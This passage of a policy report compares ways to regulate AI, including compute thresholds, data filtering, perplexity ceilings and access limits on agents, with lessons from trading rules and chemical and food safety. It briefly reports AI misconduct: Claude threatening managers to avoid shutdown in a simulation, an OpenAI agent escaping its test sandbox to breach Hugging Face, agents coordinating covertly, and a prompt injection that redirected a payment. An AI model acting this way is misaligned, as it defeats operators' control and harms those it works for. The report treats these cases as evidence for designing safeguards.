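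Outside inspectors are one remedy. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and let them monitor figures such as its compute allocation. This arrangement is voluntary and limited to one company, but a legislature could require something similar.

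### Checking the count in the hardware

A regulator could also get the figures from the hardware itself. Ansari assesses 20 hardware-level mechanisms and finds that those that monitor use vary widely in readiness.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | Deployable now | They omit a developer's own data centres and work spread over several providers |
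| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Deployable now with cooperative providers | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Near-term | A refused customer can go to other providers |
| Electricity metering | Deployable now for coarse detection | Climate simulations and other heavy computing look similar |
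| Meters on the chip | Requires research and development | No functional prototypes |

The recognition software has reached 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Identity checks have the same splitting problem as chemical regulation. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that resembles the EPA's response to that problem. Providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Providers would still need to coordinate, because none of them can count the chip-hours that others have sold.

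On-chip meters would be the nearest equivalent to a monitor in a smokestack. In Petrie's design, thousands of small security blocks on the chip each keep an allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. A second design puts a single guard processor and the AI chip together inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This is easier to protect, but everything depends on one component, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The cheapest option uses counters that the H100 already has. But Nvidia built them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against cheating because they can be reached through the chip's firmware.

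Ansari argues that protection for chips shouldn't have to be perfect. International nuclear inspectors use seals that show tampering, and similar seals could be enough for chips. That seems right for domestic law, since a large company caught breaking a seal has a lot to lose.

Time is the bigger obstacle. Ansari quotes an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling sixfold each year, it would be about 19,000 times lower after five and a half years, the shortest time in that estimate. A projection that long deserves little weight, but even a much slower decline would leave the meters useful mainly for the largest runs. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on LessWrong after Anthropic's disclosure, made the same connection. It raised the worry that plans for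 international agreements depend on monitoring every cluster big enough to matter, and that clusters too small to monitor may already be big enough. A reply pointed out that McCandlish had spoken only of "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may well be above 10²⁶.

### Moving the line, or asking less of it

Legislators knew that the thresholds would become outdated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends a way to replace the metric as well as update its value. SB 53 requires a state department to review its definitions every year and recommend changes. The Commission can amend the European threshold, but Ansari notes that the Act contains no automatic formula for doing so. The compute needed to reach a given capability halves every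 eight months, so if an authority takes two years to agree on a change, developers will by then need only one-eighth as much compute to reach the capability the threshold originally marked.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a more modest defence of compute, as a first filter only. Compute would decide which models deserve a closer look, and tests of the finished model would decide how much the developer has to do. This answers the complaint that compute predicts particular harms badly, because the filter doesn't have to predict them. But models that the filter misses would get no second look, so the threshold should be low. If the next step is an inexpensive test, including a few harmless models adds little work, whereas too high a threshold leaves out models like the sub-10²⁶ ones that Anthropic described. On this reasoning, McCandlish's 10²⁵ is easier to defend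 than 10²⁶, if the duties just above the threshold are light.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A rule on training data looks more promising for specific dangers than a limit on compute, because it concerns what a model learned rather than how much training it received. Such a rule resembles the precursor regulation more than the chlorine rules. The developer would leave out a narrow class of material, such as technical papers useful for making biological weapons, and keep the rest.

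O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some on filtered data. The filter first flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, which took little compute. A trained classifier could then examine the flagged documents more closely and return the harmless ones to the training data. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training. The filtered models did markedly worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and no worse on unrelated subjects.

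The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by the usual methods, which adjust a model after training. This is important for models that anyone can download, because users can remove refusals that were trained into a model, and later access rules can't restrict copies on private computers.

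By the formula above, these models each took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, several hundred times less than the EU threshold. Whether filtering works as well on frontier models is uncertain. A much larger model might piece together the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, and preventing that would require filtering out more data, which would make the model somewhat less useful for legitimate research.

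Filtering training data is less effective for agents with a web browser, because they can look up what their developer left out. In the experiment, the filtered models could use the dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool would. Most of what goes wrong with agents also requires no dangerous information. The furniture maker's purchasing agent sent €40,000 to a thief using only its ability to read invoices and make payments, and no filter could remove that ability without making the agent useless.

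A regulator would also have difficulty checking compliance with a data rule. A training set is harder to inspect than a tank of chlorine because it may contain trillions of tokens and the developer usually treats it as a trade secret. Testing the finished model for the knowledge the rule was meant to exclude is probably easier than searching the data, but that is closer to an outcome rule.

### A ceiling on capability, measured by perplexity

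On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argued that companies need shared rules because cautious ones would otherwise fall behind. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

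Unlike the compute lines, this would be a real ceiling, at least until the safeguards exist. Its proposed yardstick is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Testers then give it text it has not seen and record the probability pᵢ that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over n tokens,

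log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ,

and a lower score is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Researchers also call this quantity the pretraining loss.

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed the idea in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from the single process of prediction, so progress in prediction is what should be tracked. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but does not know which abilities they will be. Developers would commit not to cross a common log-perplexity limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

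Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute, which is that the score stays the same when a better method makes the same prediction with a sixth of the computing. Recent data suggest this matters. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted lines to the scores OpenAI published and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.90, the level of several of OpenAI's 2024 models, to 0.70 would take nine years at the old rate and about 15 months at the new one. However, OpenAI measured the scores on a small amount of its own code, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

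Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but finds three faults with using it as the basis for a limit.

The score leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, above all reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures, which use Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

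| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in capability. A ceiling at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly equal losses and capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. Leaving out reinforcement learning is especially bad when regulating agents, because that is where models practise using tools and completing long tasks. Don't Worry About the Vase adds that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. A perplexity ceiling set just below GPT-4's score would have permitted most of the progress that turned chatbots into agents.

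Kaplan's second objection is that companies can game the perplexity score. A developer could change its training to worsen the score without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the deliberately crude example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any word containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch anything so obvious, but are less sure about subtler cases, such as a developer that has respectable reasons for training on a somewhat different objective.

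Even honest companies would have trouble comparing scores. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, so that the sum in the formula is 1,000 for both. If one model divides the document into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their scores are 0.80 and 0.63, and a limit at 0.70 would stop only the second. A neutral body could probably fix this by testing every model on the same hidden text and dividing by the number of characters. Larsen and colleagues also think a shared test set would be fairly easy to make.

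The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone, like a limit on high-sulphur coal alone, moves activity to whatever the rule leaves out. Companies would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because models can learn to pursue the reward in ways nobody intended. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for its models and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, mentions a related point from Anthropic, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. Capability could jump if the limit ended or one company broke it.

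Pachocki anticipated part of this. The proposal includes limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and according to Larsen and colleagues it lists the gap outside pretraining as one of four difficulties. Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the limit, as long as a reasonable third party judged compliance, because an incomplete standard slows development somewhat and can be amended later. This is a fair reply to the charge of incompleteness but a weaker one to the third objection, because a limit that shifts effort towards a more dangerous kind of training could do harm before it is amended, and nobody has measured how large that shift would be.

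On Kaplan's account, a very low perplexity is good evidence that a model is powerful, but a mediocre one doesn't show that it is weak. Perplexity, like compute, is therefore better suited to adding models to a regulator's list than to clearing them. Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with auditors inside the companies to verify the figures. The post links these measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a company would wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it to develop stronger ones. This delay would apply regardless of the model's compute, data or perplexity, because it restricts how the company may use the model after training.

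## Limits on what a running agent can reach

A waiting period after training restricts what a company may do with a finished model. An access rule, such as the furniture maker's €2,000 payment cap, applies later and limits what the agent can reach while it is running. The rule works the same way whether the model took 10²³ or 10²⁶ operations to train.

An access rule applies for as long as the agent runs, and the firm can change it within minutes, for example by cutting a misbehaving purchasing agent's spending cap to zero. By contrast, a legislator cannot apply an input rule to a model that thousands of companies already use. The firm can also set different access limits for different tasks. The same model might buy boxes with a €2,000 cap and write advertisements with no bank access, while a compute threshold treats both uses alike.

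The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched in January 2026, separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow. An access rule shrinks the action-space but lets the agent choose freely among the remaining actions, so the regulator doesn't have to predict its steps.

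The furniture maker could write "never pay more than €2,000" into the agent's instructions, or have the bank refuse larger payments. The model would weigh the instruction alongside everything else it reads, including any text a thief has planted on a supplier's web page, whereas the bank would refuse the payment however the model interpreted that text. IMDA therefore prefers limits built into the system, especially for riskier actions, and leaves model-based safeguards for risks that are hard to describe in fixed rules, such as harmful content.

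### From data permissions to the off-switch

The usual principle for data is least privilege, which means an agent gets only the tools and data its task requires. Permission to read is separate from permission to change, so an agent that can only read the supplier database cannot corrupt it. Some firms keep sensitive data away from the agent altogether. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, that receives reference codes in place of salaries and bank details. Protected hardware holds the real data and does the sensitive calculations, so an attacker who takes over the agent does not get the salaries.

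Agents also need their own credentials. If the purchasing agent logs in to the bank as the finance director, the bank's records will show that the director paid the thief, and cancelling the login will lock the director out too. IMDA advises firms to give each agent a separate identity, tied to a person or department responsible for it, with authority that expires and that the agent cannot pass on. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Most existing login systems assume that each account belongs to one person and that permissions rarely change, so they are poorly suited to an agent that works for several people or creates other agents.

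Spending limits need to cap the total as well as each payment. The €2,000 cap would have stopped the €40,000 transfer to the thief, but not twenty transfers of €2,000. Terminal 3's payroll agent has a cap on the total. Before each monthly run, the human resources director signs an authorisation with a ceiling equal to base salaries plus a margin, and the hardware blocks anything above it.

An agent can be required to get a person's approval before it takes an action that nobody can undo. IMDA's examples include deleting data permanently, sending messages and making payments. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands showed that people check badly when requests come too often, so it helps to ask them less often. Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check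 each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer decides. It has no access to the remaining 10%, which include security changes, so nobody has to stay alert to keep it out.

IMDA also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an action and how quickly they respond, since a reviewer who approves everything within two seconds is probably not reading the requests. If the system cannot reach a reviewer, it should refuse the action.

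The last kind of limit is a way to stop the agent from outside, for example by revoking its credentials or closing its network connection. This must work without the agent's cooperation, because an ordinary software fault can leave a program unable to respond to commands, and in Anthropic's simulation, Claude threatened its managers to avoid a shutdown.

### Checks before an order reaches the market

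Stock markets have long used limits of this kind on trading programs, which send orders on their own, with real money, faster than anyone can read them. These programs choose from far fewer actions than an AI agent does, which makes limits easier to write, so the evidence from trading probably makes access rules look a little better than they would for AI agents.

In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, including when their customers trade through them. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker needs controls reasonably designed to do the following before an order goes in:

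- reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- reject orders with an implausible price or size, whether singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates
- keep out anyone the broker has not authorised, and block trades that a customer may not make

Suppose a customer has a limit of $5 million and has already used $4.8 million of it. An otherwise ordinary order for $300,000 fails the first check, and the exchange never receives it. The rule, which the SEC adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), also requires that surveillance staff get immediate reports of completed trades.

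The rule contains no dollar figures, so each broker sets its own "appropriate" limits. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. In the terms used here, this is an access rule inside a process rule, because the law requires a block and specifies at what point it must act, but leaves the firm to choose how strict it is. The financial controls must stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so customers cannot loosen their own limits.

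### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, about a year after the market access rule took effect, a software error caused the firm to lose more than $460 million, according to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The error began with a function of Knight's order router that the firm stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the function that counted the shares already traded, and nobody retested the rest. In late July 2012 a technician installing new software on the router's eight servers missed one, and nobody checked the work.

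From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began filling customers' orders and, without a working count, did not stop. It turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million per minute of the error.

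Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but no automatic block enforced it. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in under a second. Senior staff saw the account growing on a screen that did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Another control capped prices, but it did not cover these orders because they were received before the market opened.

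Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new software from the seven working servers, which then failed in the same way as the eighth.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. This was less than 3% of what the error had already cost the firm, so the fine can't have added much to Knight's reasons for avoiding such a failure. Some other investors also got worse prices because of the error. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume.

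The rule did not prevent this, even though Knight had carried out much of the process. Its compliance staff had compiled an inventory of controls, and its chief executive had signed a certificate, though a drafting error meant that it confirmed only that the firm had "processes" in place. But Knight lacked the automatic block. The case is good evidence that a limit on a fast system has to be automatic, because a block at $2 million would have taken effect before anyone looked at the screen. It is weaker evidence of how well the rule works overall, because nobody can count the failures it prevented at other brokers.

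### Stop functions and trading halts

European law also requires a stop function. Under the *Kill functionality* article of the EU's rules on algorithmic trading, an investment firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to. It must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. ESMA, the EU markets regulator, considers the function essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly (*Kill functionality*, 2017).

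The word "unexecuted" is important because a stop button at Knight would have prevented further trades but not reversed the completed ones. Similarly, a firm that halts its purchasing agent keeps the money that has not left yet but has to ask the bank to recover the rest. The duty to trace each order matters too, because a company that runs forty agents on one shared login can't stop one without stopping them all.

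Exchanges can also stop everybody at once. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close halts all share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% halts it again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. (The two shorter halts do not apply near the end of the day.)

The evidence on such halts is mixed. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in trading of the main S&P 500 futures contract gave buyers time to return, and the contract's price stabilised. In March 2020 the 7% halt took effect on four days. Trading resumed without disorder each time, but on two of those days the index then fell considerably further.

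China's experience was worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The market hit both thresholds on the first trading day and again three days later, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the scheme. One explanation is that the thresholds were so close together that investors rushed to sell before the market shut, which drove prices towards the limit, a pattern economists call a magnet effect. Halts in individual securities can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015 US markets had nearly 1,300 of them, mostly in exchange-traded funds, and traders struggled to price a fund when some of the shares in it were not trading.

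A halt seems to work best when it is brief and nobody gains by rushing to act before it starts. AI agents have no equivalent of an exchange where an authority could pause them all. A payment network or a large model provider comes closest, but pausing either would also stop much useful work.

### What regulators ask of AI agents

Regulators have so far mostly issued guidance for AI agents. Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA revised the framework in May 2026 after comments from more than 60 companies, and added advice on OpenClaw. This open-source assistant, which people control through chat apps, launched with few security controls. IMDA advises against using it as it stands on systems that handle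 payments or sensitive data, and recommends using several narrow agents instead of one all-powerful agent. Before launch, the deployer should attempt forbidden actions to check that the restrictions work.

In Europe, data protection law makes some of this compulsory. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to process only the personal data that their purpose requires. A deployer that gives an agent access to a whole customer database to answer one customer's question may therefore be in breach even if no data leaks. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) applies the law to agents in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). Its suggested measures include access policies, lists of approved services, separate compartments in the agent's memory, and hard limits on the number of steps an agent may take.

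Memory needs its own controls because an agent may keep personal data there after the task that required it is over. The law firm A&O Shearman makes this point in its summary, *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective*, which also identifies employees setting up agents without oversight as a problem. An access policy does little to limit these agents if the company doesn't know they exist.

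In *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), the French data protection authority (CNIL) and the country's advisory council on AI (CIANum) warn more broadly that agents which act more independently, often with several connected to one coordinating system, weaken users' control over where their data goes. The note is exploratory, as the title of a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2026) indicates, so it is closer to a list of problems than a set of duties.

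### When agents cross the boundary

Access rules depend on the limits holding, and in July 2026 some did not. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in an environment meant to contain its agents. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an agent pursued the test so aggressively that it escaped this environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and later published its own report on the breach, as Underhill (2026) describes in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*.

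A second boundary, between the agents, had also failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had authorised.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had not "gone rogue", because it did what it was asked and found a way to cheat. His description is reasonable but should not reassure regulators, because if he is right, an agent with no hostile intent can still break through a boundary when doing so makes its goal easier to reach.

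The incident is strong evidence against trusting a closed environment just because its builder believes it is closed, but weaker evidence against access rules in general. OpenAI was testing how well agents attack computer systems, and those agents worked as a group. The furniture maker's agent buys cardboard boxes and works alone, though it could well be using an equally capable model.

Evidence from trading is of limited use here, because Knight's router never tried to get around the $2 million limit. If an agent might try, the limit has to be somewhere the agent cannot alter it, such as at the bank. Somebody also has to test the limit by attacking it before launch, and keep watching afterwards. Losses at Knight mounted before people could react, but an attack that lasts for days leaves plenty of time to press a stop button if somebody notices it.

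### Harm within the limits, and limits that widen

An agent can also do harm without crossing any boundary. Reading the customer list and sending emails may both be part of its job, but emailing the customer list to a stranger is a data breach. Mistakes can build up in a similar way. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents a stock figure, which leads to a series of wrong orders that may each look normal. It also warns that pricing agents at different companies could watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones, even if nobody told them to collude.

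The market access rule deals with part of this problem by limiting total amounts of money. FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, criticises firms in its *Market Access Rule* for relying on separate controls without considering them together. Information has no comparable total, but a firm can forbid combinations of permissions instead. Meta, the owner of Facebook, proposed in 2025 that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted material, reaching sensitive data or systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. The purchasing agent had all three, since it read a supplier's web page, had access to the firm's bank account and could send money. Under this proposal, it would have needed a person's approval to pay.

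Checking combinations is only practical for an agent with few tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, while fifty tools form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. These counts leave out the order of the steps and what the agent writes in an email. Least privilege therefore also keeps the review manageable, though somebody still has to recognise a harmful combination before it happens.

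Pressure to widen permissions may be harder to deal with. Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's framework, runs 26 internal agents around the clock and gives them access to as much information as possible. This access makes them useful, because they can warn engineers that a planned upgrade clashes with a marketing campaign. The company was stricter with its first public-facing agent, which works from a selected set of data and receives outsiders' messages only after employees have vetted them. It already expects to drop the vetting as the agent becomes more reliable. That may turn out to be reasonable, but firms mostly have an incentive to loosen limits, since they notice a limit's drawbacks every day and rarely see the harm it prevents.

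Brokers loosen their limits even under a binding rule. FINRA finds firms that set unreasonable thresholds for their type of business, change them during the day without proper approval, or fail to reverse a temporary increase. An expiry date helps prevent temporary increases from staying in place. Terminal 3's authorisation covers a single payroll run, so the permission lapses unless the director renews it. A law could require expiry dates and a written reason for every increase without setting any firm's limits. The director might still start signing the renewal each month without reading it.

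## Safety management duties in chemical plants and food factories

A renewal stops protecting people once the director signs it without reading it. Process rules are especially prone to this failure because they consist of procedures. American food factories and chemical plants have worked under process rules since the 1990s. In that time, researchers have measured some of the effects, and inspectors have found many plans with large gaps.

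### Apple juice in seven steps

Food regulators use hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), a method that dates back to the early US space programme, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Juice HACCP Approaches a Milestone*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made it compulsory for seafood in 1995, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) did the same for meat and poultry in 1996. The FDA extended the requirement to juice in *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point* (2001), mainly because of a 1996 outbreak of the bacterium *E. coli* O157:H7 from contaminated juice. The producer pleaded guilty to breaking food safety laws and accepted a $1.5 million fine, a record at the time according to Buzby and Crutchfield.

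Testing the finished food is the obvious alternative, but Coglianese and Lazer explain why it is not enough. Laboratory results can arrive after perishable food has left the factory, and bacteria can cluster in one part of a batch, so a clean sample proves little about the rest. HACCP instead controls the steps that make the food safe. A hypothetical apple juice maker would go through them as follows (the temperatures and times are illustrative):

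1. List the hazards. The firm draws a flow chart from the arriving apples to the sealed bottle and asks what could go wrong at each stage. Fallen apples may carry bacteria from animal droppings, rotten ones may contain patulin (a toxin that mould produces), and the filling machine may chip a bottle.
2. Find the critical control points, the steps where the firm can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For bacteria this is the pasteuriser, which heats the juice. Heat does not destroy patulin, so the control point for patulin is the sorting table, where workers throw out rotten apples.
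3. Set a critical limit for each point. In the pasteuriser, the juice must stay at 71°C or more for at least six seconds.
4. Monitor. A sensor logs the temperature continuously, and a worker checks the flow rate every hour.
5. Correct. If the temperature drops to 68°C, the operator stops the line. The firm must then remove the cause, take steps against a repeat and keep the underheated juice off the market.
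6. Verify. Someone checks the sensor against a reference thermometer, and the firm reviews whether the whole plan still works.
7. Record. The firm keeps the plan, the readings and the corrections where an inspector can see them.

The firm makes most of these choices itself, but the FDA did fix one number. The proposal in FDA (1998) combined the seven steps with a "5-log reduction", meaning that the treatment must cut the number of dangerous bacteria by a factor of 100,000. If D is the time that kills 90% of the bacteria at a given temperature, then heating the juice for t seconds gives

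log reduction = t / D.

If D is 1.2 seconds, six seconds of heating give a reduction of exactly 5. If the pump runs 20% too fast, the juice is heated for only five seconds, the reduction falls to about 4.2, and nearly seven times as many bacteria survive. The juice rule is a process rule that contains an outcome standard, because the government sets the required reduction in bacteria and lets the firm choose how to achieve it.

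American firms do not need approval for a HACCP plan before they use it, though an inspector may later find it inadequate. Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance. Coglianese and Lazer attribute the difference to money, since the FDA has few inspectors for the number of sites it covers.

HACCP also needs a step where someone can control the hazard. In the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, a critic of the method points out that raw oysters have no such step, and that illnesses from them nearly doubled by 2011 despite the seafood rule. The increase doesn't show that HACCP made oysters less safe, but the critic is right about the missing step. The furniture maker's purchasing agent is more like raw oysters than juice, because no filter reliably removes planted instructions from a web page before the agent reads it. The firm therefore has to put its control later,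 at the payment.

### From hazard analysis to audit in a chemical plant

The two American chemical programmes followed a series of disasters, above all the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. OSHA adopted its process safety management standard in 1992 to protect workers. The EPA's Risk Management Program, which dates from 1996, also protects a plant's neighbours. A plant with enough chlorine on site to exceed both programmes' thresholds can satisfy both agencies with one system.

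The process hazard analysis is the core of that system. The plant examines each process separately, asks what could go wrong, and ranks the processes by factors such as how many workers an accident could affect and what has gone wrong before. If the plant's team finds, for example, that a hose could split while chlorine flows from a rail car into a tank, it lists what would prevent or limit the release, such as a gas detector, an automatic shut-off valve or better training.

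The plant writes the findings into its operating procedures. The EPA specifies what these must cover, including normal running, temporary operations, emergency shutdown and the restart afterwards, because instructions for normal running may be useless during a restart. Workers must have refresher training at least every three years. Under OSHA's standard, the plant must certify its procedures every year and audit its compliance every three years.

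Another element, management of change, requires a safety review before the plant changes its equipment or methods. Knight Capital could have benefited from such a review before it changed its order router in 2005.

The EPA also requires the plant to estimate how far a serious release could spread beyond its site, write a risk management plan and send the agency a summary. The plant must give one qualified person or position overall responsibility for the programme, and document who is responsible for any part that this person delegates. *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process Risks* (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006) describes this as an advance on OSHA's standard, which concentrates on technical elements and leaves their place in the plant's general management mostly implicit. But the paper also criticises both the EPA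 and the European Union for writing requirements that don't let anyone tell in advance whether a management system will be effective.

Massachusetts requires much less under its Toxics Use Reduction Act, the planning law described earlier. A large user of toxic chemicals must trace how they flow through the factory, look for ways to use less and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan. The plan stays confidential, so neighbours cannot use it to pressure the firm. Firms do not have to carry out the plan, but about 80% of the factories in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The factories were reporting on themselves, and those that had completed only some of their projects were counted, but the result suggests that planning revealed savings that firms had overlooked.

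### Comparing plants with and without the duty

Massachusetts also reported that emissions of toxic chemicals fell by 87% between 1990 and 1999. Many New England states without a comparable planning programme also did better than the national average, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

A study can deal with this problem by subtracting the change in a group that the rule did not cover. If illnesses from a regulated food fall by 600 a year and illnesses from similar unregulated foods fall by 100, the rule gets credit for 500. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works if the two groups would otherwise have changed by about the same amount. The main results on food and pollution vary a good deal in whether they have such a group:

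| Source | What it examined | Comparison group? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennear | Toxic chemical planning laws in 14 states | Yes | Larger falls in releases and more reduction at source |
| Minor and Parrett | Juice HACCP, 1998–2008 | Yes | 462 to 508 fewer illnesses a year |
| USDA figures in Coglianese and Lazer | Meat and poultry HACCP | No, before and after only | *Salmonella* down by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product |
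| Massachusetts figures in Coglianese and Lazer | The state's planning law, 1990–1999 | No, before and after only | Use of toxic chemicals down 41%, emissions down 87% |

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) provides the best evidence for planning itself. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and the study followed just over 31,000 factories inside and outside those states. Factories under the laws cut the total weight of their toxic releases more than the others did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at source, for example by changing an ingredient, which planning duties are meant to encourage.

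The comparison removes nationwide trends, but it can't fully rule out that the 14 states were also tightening other rules. The factories also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* argues that closer monitoring could push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can check the figures. A factory that studies its chemicals for the first time may discover releases it never counted, which would make a planning law look worse than it is. A factory that fears the regulator, however, has an incentive to underreport.

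*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* is consistent with Bennear's findings. It covers nearly 6,500 factories over 16 years, uses differences in when states and the federal government adopted pollution-prevention programmes, and finds that releases fell by 11% to 15%. The programmes include measures that the study classes as voluntary, so this range does not show the effect of compulsory planning alone.

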